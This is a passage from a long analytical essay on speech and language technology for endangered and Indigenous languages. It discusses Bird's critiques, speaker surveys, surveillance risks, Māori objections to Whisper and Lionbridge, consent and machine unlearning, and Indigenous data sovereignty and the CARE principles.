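Bird once believed that linguists could revive an endangered language by recording it, using software to transcribe the recordings faster, and turning the transcripts into dictionaries and lessons. In his 2020 paper, he argues that this plan leaves out the speakers and rests on a mistaken view of why languages disappear.

Bird begins with the "zero-resource scenario", in which researchers build speech tools from recordings alone, as if nobody knew anything about the language. He recounts that a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want his transcriptions, his dictionary or his list of the language's sounds. Bird replies that linguists have classified every language and that there is always a word list, and usually someone to ask. Researchers can fairly answer that they make the problem hard on purpose. Methods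 for learning from untranscribed speech came partly from such work, and Meta's recogniser now depends on them. But that does not justify ignoring a dictionary when the aim is to build a working tool.

Bird also criticises "gold data", clean recordings of one person talking. People normally speak to somebody, with interruptions, gestures and shared knowledge, and clean recordings lose most of this. Meta's recent work partly addresses this, because its transcribers marked laughter and hesitation and its speakers talked freely. One speaker, for example, began by imagining life as a bird and ended by explaining how local birds nest. Even so, Meta's checkers counted a chirping bird or a crowing rooster in the background as a critical error, and always counted a second human voice as one. Bird also reports that some speakers dislike seeing their slips preserved in faithful transcripts and would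 rather leave a polished version.

He also objects to calling a language "unwritten", which makes speech sound like a defect that writing will fix. Meta's recogniser includes only languages with an established writing system, so communities without one would have to adopt one first. This can do harm. Bird (2024) reports in *Must NLP be Extractive?* that when speakers of Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language with about 2,000 speakers, received a standard spelling, they learned that there was a correct way to write their language and that they did not know it. Some became ashamed to write at all.

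Bird finds "scant evidence" that 25 years of documentation have done much to save languages. A language's survival depends on things like whether parents speak it to their children, which an archive does not change. But records can be indispensable later. Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had lost its last fluent speakers by about 1900. Jessie Little Doe Baird and others have revived it since the 1990s from written sources, including a missionary's 1663 Bible and letters and deeds by Wampanoag writers. The records lay unused for generations until Wampanoag people wanted them, which supports Bird's view of what matters most. The case also gives a reason to record languages whose speakers have no plans for them yet, provided those speakers agree.

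### Standardised, local and contact languages

Developers usually place languages on one scale, from data-rich to data-poor. Stanford HAI's *How can AI support language digitization* describes a similar series of stages, from developing a script to machine translation and large language models. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, instead groups languages by what people use them for.

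Bird distinguishes standardised, local and contact languages. Standardised languages have a fixed spelling and are used in schools and mass media. He includes languages that are still being standardised, such as Irish and Zulu. Local languages are small and mainly oral, and people use them with family and neighbours. These communities use contact languages, such as creoles and regional varieties of large languages like Aboriginal English, to communicate with outsiders. In his 2024 paper, Bird counts about 500 languages supported by institutions and 6,500 oral ones. He wants translation and speech recognition for standardised and contact languages, but not as the default for local ones.

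This narrows the disagreement. Bird does not object to building a speech recogniser for Hausa. But at least roughly 1,100 of the 1,600 languages on Meta's lists must fall outside his 500, and these are mostly the languages for which Meta has the least data.

Bird illustrates his approach with emergency warnings. Software would translate a warning into English, a bilingual person would explain it in Aboriginal English, and others would pass it on in local languages. These people could also correct bad advice, which even a perfect translation would preserve. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Australian government told Aboriginal people in overcrowded houses to stand apart from each other, when "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense. Villagers on the Indonesian island of Flores risked landslides if they followed the standard tsunami advice to run to higher ground.

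Relying on bilingual neighbours has drawbacks, though. A woman who speaks only a local language may not want her nephew to interpret at the clinic, and a machine would give her more privacy. Contact languages are also often badly served. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) notes that Nigerian Pidgin has over 100 million speakers but little technological support. Working on Pidgin first would reach far more people than adding hundreds of village languages.

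A language can also belong to more than one of Bird's groups. An African scholar once suggested to him that a translation app could help a friend in Switzerland learn traditional cooking from her grandmother in Nigeria. Bird asked which of more than twenty Yorùbá dialects the app would use, and how it would translate the names of utensils that have no English equivalent. The friend already spoke some Yorùbá and wanted to learn more. Yorùbá has newspapers and a standard spelling, but between the friend and her grandmother it works like a local language, and an app that taught her a few words at a time would suit her better than one that translated for her.

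Bird tried something similar in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. People there had often avoided his transcription sessions, but all eight he asked to record walking tours of the settlement were keen to take part. He suggests an app that could use a learner's location to offer words for what is there.

### What speakers say they want

Surveys give some support to both sides. In the largest recent one, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, analysed 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 of Indonesia's more than 700 local languages. Respondents rated six tools for their own language. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1:

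importance = (3a + 2b + c) / 3n

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of people who answered "very important", "important" and "not very important", and *n* is the total number who answered. The last two columns of the table show how far the scores from speakers of threatened and nearly extinct languages differed from the overall score.

| Tool | All (811) | Threatened (196) | Nearly extinct (17) |
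|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.86 | +4% | 0% |
| Translation | 0.77 | +4% | −21% |
| Grammar checker | 0.70 | +6% | −35% |
| Text to speech | 0.68 | +6% | −25% |
| Speech to text | 0.68 | +8% | −28% |
| Digital assistant | 0.66 | +9% | −14% |

Speakers of threatened languages wanted the tools most, which is good evidence that outsiders are not the only people who care about them. However, the sample leans towards enthusiasts. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and an online form, and over 80% of respondents had been to university. The translation score is also not fully comparable with the others, because the researchers asked people to tick reasons for wanting translation. They did not ask respondents to choose between a search engine and a teacher. About 11% of respondents opposed using public text or recordings to build such tools at all.

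Seventeen people are too few to represent speakers of nearly extinct languages. Al Kautsar's team also interviewed an official who said the Beilel community had turned down government help to revive its language. Only five pairs of siblings still understood any of it, and they used other languages every day. The researchers conclude that developers should hurry to build tools before other languages decline this far. The case could equally support Bird's argument that a community has the right to give up its language.

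What speakers want from language technology also varies between countries. In a survey summarised by Al Kautsar and colleagues, 327 speakers of German dialects cared more about digital assistants that understand dialect than about translation or spell-checking. More than 1,200 speakers of Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian strongly favoured bringing their languages into digital use. Interviews in six Creole-speaking communities pointed to transcription as the main unmet need, although the communities differed in how much technology they wanted.

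Small Indigenous communities often have priorities other than machine translation. Roland Kuhn, who works on Indigenous language technology in Canada, reports that of all the communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in it. The others wanted tools for learning and using their languages. An Australian survey that Bird cites found that most people saw language activities as a way to strengthen identity and wellbeing, and were less concerned with becoming fluent. The Inuit are probably more interested in translation because the government of Nunavut, a mostly Inuit territory, has to provide services in Inuit languages. Speakers of a national language with millions of users have plenty to translate because they meet it in offices, courts and newspapers, but few people need a translator in a village where everyone also speaks English.

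### Whether tools keep a language in use

A popular tool may do nothing to help a language survive. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) identifies a common assumption in work on small and endangered languages, that people will use and preserve these languages if technology is available for them. Keren and colleagues make the related claim that a lack of technology speeds up the move to dominant languages. Languages with good software do tend to be healthier, but this is partly because companies build software for languages that already have schools, readers and money.

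Cherokee shows that software alone is not enough. Apple added the Cherokee script to the iPhone in 2010, but the language still has few young speakers. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (2022) proposes a website where Cherokee speakers, learners and researchers could share materials and play language games. This sounds more useful than a keyboard because it would bring learners together with speakers, but it is still only a plan.

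The clearest language recoveries began with children. Māori preschools spread across New Zealand in the 1980s without any language software. Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, opened its first such nursery in 1997, four years before Wikipedia existed. Technology helped later. National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?* profiles Fabrizio Brecciaroli, an Italian translator who had never met a Sámi person when he took an online course in Inari Sámi. He became a leading figure in its revival. The movement gained a valuable recruit through the internet, but it already had teachers and small children who spoke the language.

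Some causes of language loss cannot be fixed by any tool. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) describes speakers of endangered languages who have almost no political voice, and a growing city that has built over a Manegacha-speaking village's land. A Manegacha speech recogniser would not return the land or give the villagers a say over their schools. It could still let their grandchildren search old recordings, which would be useful even if the language keeps declining.

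To find out whether tools increase the use of a language, researchers would have to follow similar families with and without the tools for years and record which language the children speak at home. Counting downloads would not be enough, since people can install an app out of loyalty and never open it.

### Surveillance and machine-written text

Software that transcribes a health worker's notes can also transcribe a tapped phone call. Keren's team acknowledge that others could use their recogniser for surveillance or unwanted censorship. Intelligence agencies saw this use early, and the team's training data includes telephone speech in 17 languages from Babel, an American intelligence research agency's programme to make recordings in little-studied languages searchable. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech company, had helped the police to build a database of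 voices and to develop a system for identifying particular people in phone calls.

A rich state that wants to monitor speakers of a language can pay for its own recordings, so refusing to publish a corpus may only delay it. An open speech recogniser mainly lowers the cost of surveillance for poorer governments and local police forces. How much this matters depends on the speakers' situation. Hausa speakers in a Nigerian clinic may gain far more than they risk, but a persecuted minority may be safer if its language remains hard for machines to process.

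Poor machine-written text is already a widespread problem. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and found machine-written passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. Small editions have few people who can correct such text. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* records that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to that edition in two decades.

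Programmes that add languages can make this worse, because models learn to read a language before they can write it well. Alastruey and colleagues hope to narrow the gap, but for now translating out of a small language is much safer than translating into it. A bad translation in either direction misleads the person who asked for it, but one into Yorùbá can also be published online and end up in the next crawl. Many speakers also mainly want tools that understand their language. The Indonesians' most common request was for translation from their regional language into Indonesian, and the German dialect speakers preferred assistants that understand dialect to tools that produce it. Developers could therefore release translation out of a language first, and wait to release translation into it until fluent speakers have checked the output.

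## Consent when a language belongs to many people

In 2018 Lionbridge, an American translation company, offered to pay Māori speakers to record their voices. Four years later OpenAI released a speech recogniser it had trained on Māori recordings from the web, apparently without asking anyone. Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station in Kaitāia, objected to both. Since Lionbridge had asked the speakers, Te Hiku's objection must be that one speaker's agreement isn't enough when a language belongs to many people.

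### What each kind of permission covers

Suppose an elder in Kaitāia tells a radio station how her grandfather got his name. The station puts the interview on YouTube with English subtitles, and a company copies it to train a speech recogniser. Four kinds of permission could apply.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | The elder | Her voice, for the uses she knew about |
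| Copyright licence | Usually the station | Copying this recording |
| Website opt-out | Whoever runs the website | Future visits by crawlers that obey it |
| Collective consent | Her family, tribe or people | Uses that affect people other than her |

When the elder agreed to an interview in 1995, the interviewer could not have told her about software that learns from the web. European data protection law would let her withdraw her consent, because a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data. But her story is also about relatives who never spoke to the station. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, the computer scientist Kevin Shedlock calls the idea that an individual can own data "a very Pākehā one" (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent). He considers information about a family or tribe to be collective, because many people hold it at once.

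Copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it, so an archive may be able to license a recording of an elder against her family's wishes. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux tribal council banished the Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit that had recorded elders for years. The nonprofit held the copyright in the teaching materials it made from their speech. The elders had agreed to be recorded, but some of their descendants found they needed the nonprofit's permission to reuse the recordings.

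According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku avoided the big global platforms because their terms require users to sign over certain rights to the recordings they upload. It built its own platform, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use.

Copyright does not cover a language itself. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre once asked Wikipedia to remove its article on palawa kani, a language the centre is reviving. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused, arguing that copyright can't stop people from using or discussing an entire language.

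Copyright can also take a resource away from speakers. Masakhane had used JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses' texts, but the corpus's main distributor stopped offering it after the Jehovah's Witnesses refused permission. The Jehovah's Witnesses were entitled to refuse, but they do not represent the speakers of the languages in the corpus. No language community had decided to release it or could keep it available.

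### Website opt-outs

A website's operator can block crawlers with a robots.txt file and can also forbid copying in its terms of service. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training data, checked about 14,000 web domains used in three large corpora, including C4. Within a year, robots.txt files had closed more than 5% of the text in C4 to AI crawlers, and more than 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

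Opt-outs have become more common, at least among news organisations. The 2025 study *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. European Union law gives these opt-outs some legal force, because it allows commercial text and data mining only where the copyright holder has not reserved the right in machine-readable form.

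Publishers' opt-out signals do not show what a language's speakers want. A newspaper may block crawlers because it hopes to sell its archive to the same companies. In a language with only one or two online publishers, one manager's decision can withhold most of the news text from crawlers, whether or not readers would like a translation tool. Opting out also does not remove copies that a crawler has already made. OpenAI first told website owners how to block its training crawler in August 2023, almost a year after releasing Whisper.

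### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent is a standard for decisions by a whole people. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means early enough to change or stop the plan. "Informed" means people know who is behind a project, what it is for and what it could do to them. The people must also be able to refuse. Governments and companies have mostly applied the standard to mines, dams and forestry, where it is usually clear whose land is at stake.

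The best-known statement of the standard of free, prior and informed consent is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to four. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over it. It does not mention languages or consent. Article 13 covers languages, and Article 11 requires states to offer redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without such consent. Applying the standard to speech data therefore requires reading the three articles together.

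The declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall mainly on states. A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to aligning federal laws with the declaration. New Zealand's government stated in its 2023 coalition agreement that it does not regard the declaration as legally binding. The Treaty of Waitangi carries more weight there, but it binds the Crown, not foreign companies.

Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Chandran (2023) that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or let them see it, and that a tribe's power to restrict collection ends at the reservation's borders. For example, a crawler can copy a tribe's recordings from a server in another state.

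The standard also covers only some of the languages that critics of data collection worry about. The declaration does not define "Indigenous", and people do not usually apply the word to the Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's largest groups. Nigeria abstained in the 2007 vote on the declaration. The blogger in Ibadan can rely on copyright and perhaps data protection law, but no recognised procedure exists for asking the Yorùbá as a people for consent.

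### Whisper and Papa Reo's three questions

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts, but does not name the websites. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, noticed that the data included 1,381 hours listed as Māori and 338 as Hawaiian.

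Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded on Papa Reo's behalf in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. The programmer Willison (2023) quotes the three questions they ask of any such project: where it got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from that data and release the result openly.

In the extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, Mahelona's team recalls being excited about adapting Whisper into a model for both Māori and English. But they objected that a foreign company had made a decision that belonged to Māori. If anyone profits from the language, they argue, it should be "Māori and Māori alone", since others once tried to wipe it out. They also worry that authoritarian governments could adapt an open model to monitor Indigenous groups.

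OpenAI has not publicly answered the three questions in any detail, and it did not respond when Chandran asked for comment in 2023. The paper's only answer to the first is that the audio came from the internet. OpenAI could reply to the second that public recordings need no special access, but this would not settle the third, because whether a company may legally train on them depends on the country. Even a licence from every broadcaster would not amount to consent from Māori as a people.

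### What the 1,381 hours measure

The figure of 1,381 hours is less reliable than the many articles repeating it suggest. A chart in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* divides the training data into 438,218 hours for transcribing English, 117,113 for transcribing other languages and 125,739 for translating speech into English. The paper lists all 1,381 hours of Māori as translation data and none as transcription data.

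OpenAI used one program to guess the language spoken in each recording and another to guess the language of its transcript. If the guesses matched, the recording became transcription data. If they differed, the software kept the recording as translation data when the transcript was in English and dropped it otherwise. An English recording with English captions would therefore count as Māori translation data if the first program mistook the speech for Māori.

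This did happen with Welsh, which had more translation data than French or Spanish but gave much worse results than expected. When Radford and colleagues inspected the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh, they found that most of it was English audio with English captions. They do not report a similar check for Māori. Other entries in the chart look doubtful too. It lists 1,614 hours of spoken Latin, and almost six times as much Norwegian Nynorsk as Norwegian, although Nynorsk is a way of writing Norwegian.

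If the program mistook only 0.3% of the English audio for Māori, it would have added about 1,300 hours, which is most of the Māori figure. Web text has a similar problem. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, describes the Māori part of the C4 web corpus as poor in quality and often mislabelled.

Whisper's test results do not show how much of its Māori data is actually in Māori. Its best version scored 10.2 for Māori on a common measure of translation quality, where higher is better, and 14.3 for Latvian, which had only 68 hours of translation data. The lower Māori score suggests that many of the hours labelled Māori were not in Māori. But Khmer scored only 6.1 with 672 hours, and the amount of data was generally a poor predictor of translation quality.

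Some of the data must have been Māori, though. The same version got 38.5% of words wrong when transcribing Māori on FLEURS, the flawed benchmark that Te Hiku audited. It did about as well in Icelandic, for which it had 16 hours of transcribed speech. It got 95% of words wrong in Yorùbá, although the chart lists 432 hours of Yorùbá translation data. Whisper could hardly have learned to spell Māori from English subtitles alone, so some recordings probably came with Māori text that the software misfiled.

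Māori television with English subtitles would also be genuine translation data, and a good deal of it is online. The amount of Māori speech OpenAI took could be close to 1,381 hours or far below it, and only OpenAI has the recordings needed to find out. For comparison, Te Hiku's archive holds about 1,000 hours of native speakers, collected over more than 30 years. Papa Reo's questions would apply just as much to 100 hours, but "1,381 hours of te reo Māori" should not be treated as a measure of what OpenAI took.

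### Lionbridge's offer

In 2018, Lionbridge openly offered to pay Māori speakers, reportedly US$45 an hour, for recordings that would help develop speech recognition. Te Hiku refused. According to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, Te Hiku's team saw the request as "indigenous data theft".

1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) reports a dispute between Te Hiku and the multinational Lionbridge. Peter-Lucas Jones, who ran Te Hiku, said American companies were looking for ways to translate apps into Indigenous languages and "sell that back". Lionbridge replied that technology often ignored minority languages, that its work mattered for the future of Māori, and that it was completely against cultural appropriation. Jones doubted that the company understood Māori custom.

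The recordings affect people who did not make them, which is a better argument for Te Hiku's position than calling a paid offer that anyone could decline "theft". One person's recordings are of little use for speech recognition, but those of a few hundred people can be enough to build software that competes with Māori translators and teachers, or that a foreign company controls. A speaker who accepts $45 an hour cannot agree to those effects on everyone else's behalf. Similarly, a woman who sends her DNA to a testing company reveals information about her brother, even if he has not consented.

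However, this argument could justify too much. A Māori teacher who gives lessons to foreigners also creates competitors for other teachers, and hardly anyone thinks she needs her tribe's permission. A French speaker wouldn't need permission to record sentences for Lionbridge either. Software does differ from a teacher, since a company can copy it millions of times, and Māori has a different history from French and far fewer speakers. These differences support consulting Māori before building such software, but they don't clearly justify stopping an individual from selling recordings of ordinary sentences.

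### Taiuru's objection

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology ethicist, challenged Te Hiku's position during the Lionbridge dispute. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, he asked, "So how does one colonise a public language?" He argued that no person or tribe owned Māori, and that it would become normal only if people used it everywhere. Campaigners had fought for everyone to use the language, which was an official one, and the 2018 budget set aside almost NZ$99 million to promote Māori language and culture through broadcasters and language bodies.

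He also pointed out that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest, because it was competing with Lionbridge, a larger company, to digitise the language. He still praised Te Hiku's work and thought both organisations were helping to revive the language. In 2015 he had drawn up ten criteria for digital colonialism. He wrote that only one could apply in this case, and that it could apply to both Te Hiku and Lionbridge. It concerns people who digitise Indigenous material without explaining the risks, including the loss of intellectual property rights.

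Te Hiku's interest is a good reason to examine its arguments, but it does not make them wrong. Lionbridge had a commercial interest too, and Te Hiku gave its tools to Māori developers free of charge. Taiuru's point about public money is stronger. A government that pays broadcasters to spread a language can expect strangers to learn it from their programmes, although taxpayers did not fund those programmes to provide OpenAI with training data.

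The same essay uses a traditional story to warn against recording. Māui asks his aunt Hine-Roriki to call her wind so that he can win a race. She refuses, so he traps her voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind and never gives it back. Taiuru takes the story as a lesson about voice recognition. Once someone has recorded our voices, he writes, we cannot get them back or control who uses them.

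His later statements seem inconsistent. In April 2023 he told Chandran that data is like land and natural resources, and that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised". In *Te reo Māori revitalisation and adaption with AI*, an undated article from the early ChatGPT period, Taiuru says that AI can only enhance the language. He argues that missionaries had already colonised it by making one dialect the standard and driving out words for Māori gods. He adds that using the language for AI does not breach the Treaty, and that he has read two legal opinions that nobody can own it. But he also says that AI can colonise Māori if developers do not design it with Māori.

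Most of these views are compatible if the language is separate from what people say in it. Taiuru wants software to teach ordinary Māori, partly because schools cannot find enough teachers. He also suggests that speakers at tribal gatherings might stop recording formal speeches and ceremonial calls, to protect the sacred knowledge in them. In Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori* (2025), he says companies have "got our language already" and a language is "not a property right", but genealogies and oral traditions need careful handling. Waatea News (2026) reports that by March 2026 he was saying AI could speed up the language's revival but carried serious risks if national policy ignored Indigenous perspectives.

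Others are also divided. In the same Te Ao Māori News article, Ngahiwi Apanui, the head of the Māori Language Commission, says it is already too late, because AI has begun to translate Māori. Gianna Leoni, who co-wrote Papa Reo's essay, says the data should stay in New Zealand and that it is wrong to pay foreign companies to do the work. Apanui is right that nobody can undo Whisper, but much Māori speech remains in archives that no company has copied, and Māori can still decide what happens to it.

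### Who can answer for a language

Māori have more institutions that could give or refuse consent than most peoples. A 2016 law recognised tribes and Māori generally as guardians of the language, and set up Te Mātāwai to lead its revival on their behalf. Tribes and language organisations choose 11 of its 13 board members, and a minister appoints the other two. Te Mātāwai would be a more obvious negotiating partner for OpenAI than a single radio station, but it has no power to stop a company from training AI on the language.

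A national body might also overlook differences between tribes. Lee Palamo, a designer building a conversational AI tutor, started with her own tribe, Ngāti Awa. She takes cultural advice from a relative, and 20 people tested the tutor at a gathering in Whakatāne. She hopes to adapt it for other dialects later. Consulting one tribe at a time is slow, but developers hear from the people whose dialect the software will use.

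Collective consent is harder when a language crosses borders. About 20,000 people speak North Sámi in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and each country has its own elected Sámi parliament. If two parliaments approved a corpus and the third refused, a developer could not easily exclude the third country's share of the language. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024), by language technologists who have long worked on Sámi, argues against taking whatever text is online. Web text may not follow current written norms, some of it is machine-generated, and developers who can't read Sámi will not notice either problem. The paper also criticises developers for ignoring the copyright and intellectual property rights in Indigenous corpora. Working with speakers would therefore improve the data and respect their rights, but it would not settle which parliament's decision a developer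 should follow.

Lane Schwartz's *Primum Non Nocere* (2022), whose title means "first, do no harm", puts the duty on researchers. He argues that research on Indigenous language data is unethical if it treats these languages merely as languages with very little data. He says researchers should know the history of the people they work with, benefit them, and answer to them for the results, and he wanted the field's main professional association to adopt these obligations. The obligations would help with university projects that need a partner community anyway, but they are harder to apply to a crawl of 1,000 languages, where the developer may not know which languages it has collected.

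Members of a community will often disagree. One of the Māori data principles reproduced by the Open University states that collective rights will prevail over individual ones "in some contexts", without specifying which. If a tribe can refuse on behalf of all its members, a young translator may lose paid work and the tools she wants, but if any member can agree, the person least worried about the risks decides for everyone.

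Defenders of a collective veto can point out that a community can always reverse a refusal but cannot take back a recording once it is released. Although this is a good reason for caution, refusal can also have permanent effects if an elder dies before anyone records her. A community can partly avoid this problem by recording elders now and deciding later who may use the recordings.

In deciding whose consent is needed, the kind of material matters more than any single voting rule. For ordinary conversation in a language that the state teaches to everyone, the speaker's informed agreement and public notice to the community may be enough. Using a genealogy requires the family's agreement, and using a ceremony requires the agreement of the people responsible for it. Taiuru and Te Hiku could probably both accept much of this, but they would still disagree about whether a foreign company should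 be allowed to sell software that speaks everyday Māori.

### Taking a language out of a trained model

The request to remove Māori from Whisper came from outside the Māori community. Margaret Mitchell (mmitchell), an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, made it in *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the company's site. She proposed working with Māori to establish how others may use their data, and retraining Whisper without it. She described her own understanding of Māori guardianship as "likely botched".

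Sanchit Gandhi, an engineer at Hugging Face, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only OpenAI had the training data. He suggested a workaround that uses the marker Whisper predicts for the language it hears before it transcribes. A user can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero, so that the model never chooses Māori. But everything the model learned from Māori recordings remains in its weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the block. The workaround also disadvantages Māori speakers who want to use Whisper.

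Mahelona joined the discussion and said Papa Reo wanted only to know "what data was used, where it came from", and how the developers had obtained it, not to access the data. He did not ask for removal in that discussion. OpenAI could have answered him without retraining anything, but it did not take part. The new version of Whisper it released in November 2023 still supported Māori.

Retraining without the disputed data is the most reliable way to remove its influence, but it is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. To remove one recording, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This works well for one person but badly for a whole people. If *n* recordings are scattered at random over *S* parts, the expected share of models that need retraining is:

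share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^n

If the training data is split at random into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, removing one recording affects 5% of the models, but removing 100 affects over 99% of them on average. A developer who expected a community to withdraw its consent would have to keep that community's recordings in a separate part from the start.

Other methods train an existing model to forget. They need less computing power, but the forgetting may be superficial. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models trained this way still had about a fifth of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the team stored the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, that share rose to about four-fifths.

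Modular models may offer a better solution. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released FlexOlmo, a language model that combines modules trained separately by different data owners. An owner can later remove its module without anyone retraining the rest. A Māori organisation could in principle join such a model on trial and leave if it disliked the results, provided nobody else had kept a copy of its module.

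Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from customers' photos, because it had misled customers about how it used their photos. Such an order works when only one company holds the model, but it would do much less about Whisper, which people all over the world have downloaded.

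Newer models can also learn from older ones. To train the November 2023 version of Whisper, OpenAI used an earlier version to transcribe about four million hours of audio. Even if OpenAI deleted every Māori recording and the first Whisper models, the newer model would keep whatever Māori it had learned from those transcripts.

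## Indigenous data sovereignty and community licences

Because it is hard to remove a language from a trained model, some communities try to set terms before anyone copies their recordings. Te Hiku Media wrote a licence for this, based on the Māori idea of guardianship, and African lawyers and companies have written others. These licences rest on the claim that a people has authority over data about itself, much as it does over its land and institutions.

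### Peoples, states and individuals

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them or derived from them, including data on their languages. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) describes it as a social movement that Indigenous peoples in English-speaking settler states began in the 1990s, and states that these peoples are "rights-holders, not stakeholders". A developer might consult stakeholders, such as charities and business partners, and then overrule them, but rights-holders can refuse to let their data be used.

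National data sovereignty is a state's control over data in its territory, and governments often pursue it by requiring companies to store data at home. If New Zealand's government moved recordings of Māori elders from an American cloud company to a server in Wellington, the state would have more control over them. Māori would have no more control than before if a ministry still decided who could use the recordings. Carroll and her co-authors argue that treating the state as the only sovereign pushes aside Indigenous nations, which never gave up the right to govern themselves.

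Indigenous data sovereignty is easy to confuse with national AI sovereignty. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’*, Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at the University of Waikato, defines "sovereign AI" as "keeping the technology within your own environment". A government minister could also use this definition to describe a national data centre.

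Personal privacy differs from Indigenous data sovereignty because it protects individuals. A developer could remove every name and identifying detail from a thousand hours of Māori conversation, then use the transcripts to build a translator. This would not violate any speaker's privacy, but Māori as a people would have had no say. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024), Kukutai says that individual rights do little to stop large companies from drawing conclusions about whole groups.

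Indigenous peoples do not all want the same rules. The Pueblos of New Mexico forbid people to take or share photographs and videos of their ceremonies, while other peoples have no such rule. It can also be unclear who should decide. Carroll and colleagues mention a Canadian study of end-of-life care among Indigenous patients in a city. The researchers could not fully apply the standard of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) developed by Canada's First Nations, because no single council governed all the patients. A corpus of Māori speech recorded in Auckland would raise the same problem, since its speakers would belong to many tribes.

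### The CARE principles and open data

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll et al., 2020) presents the best-known statement of what Indigenous peoples expect from people who use their data. Its four principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

Collective benefit means that a people should gain from data about them. A corpus that advances a linguist's career but gives the speakers nothing would not meet this principle. Canada's national Inuit organisation complained in 2018 that researchers were still the main beneficiaries of research in Inuit homelands. Authority to control is the right to govern how others collect, see and use the data. The short guide *CARE Principles* explicitly includes languages under this principle. Responsibility means that people who work with the data must maintain respectful relationships and support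 self-determination. Ethics means that Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing are the main concern at every stage, including reuse decades after the recording.

CARE was a response to the open data movement, particularly the 2016 FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* argues that such principles encourage sharing while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". For example, two organisations may both be allowed to use an open corpus of Māori speech when only one owns enough chips to train a large model on it.

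Suppose a university uses public money to record 200 hours of an Indigenous language, and the funder requires it to publish the recordings under an open licence. Under the CARE principles, the speakers' community should decide who can use the recordings, and it may want only schools to have them. The FAIR principles allow a compromise, because data can be accessible without being open to everyone. The university could list the recordings in a public catalogue and let the community decide on each request for access. A standard open licence rules out any compromise, because it lets anyone reuse the recordings and the university cannot later withdraw it from people who already have them.

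CARE does not settle who speaks for a people or what happens to a developer who ignores it. Sill's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2026) sees this as an enforcement gap, because legal institutions recognise Indigenous sovereignty but leave practical control with agencies, researchers and cloud companies. He proposes tribal law, enforceable agreements and reviewable procedures. He also wants courts and officials to treat CARE and OCAP as evidence of Indigenous norms when they interpret contracts or choose remedies, instead of dismissing them as voluntary ethics.

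### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licences

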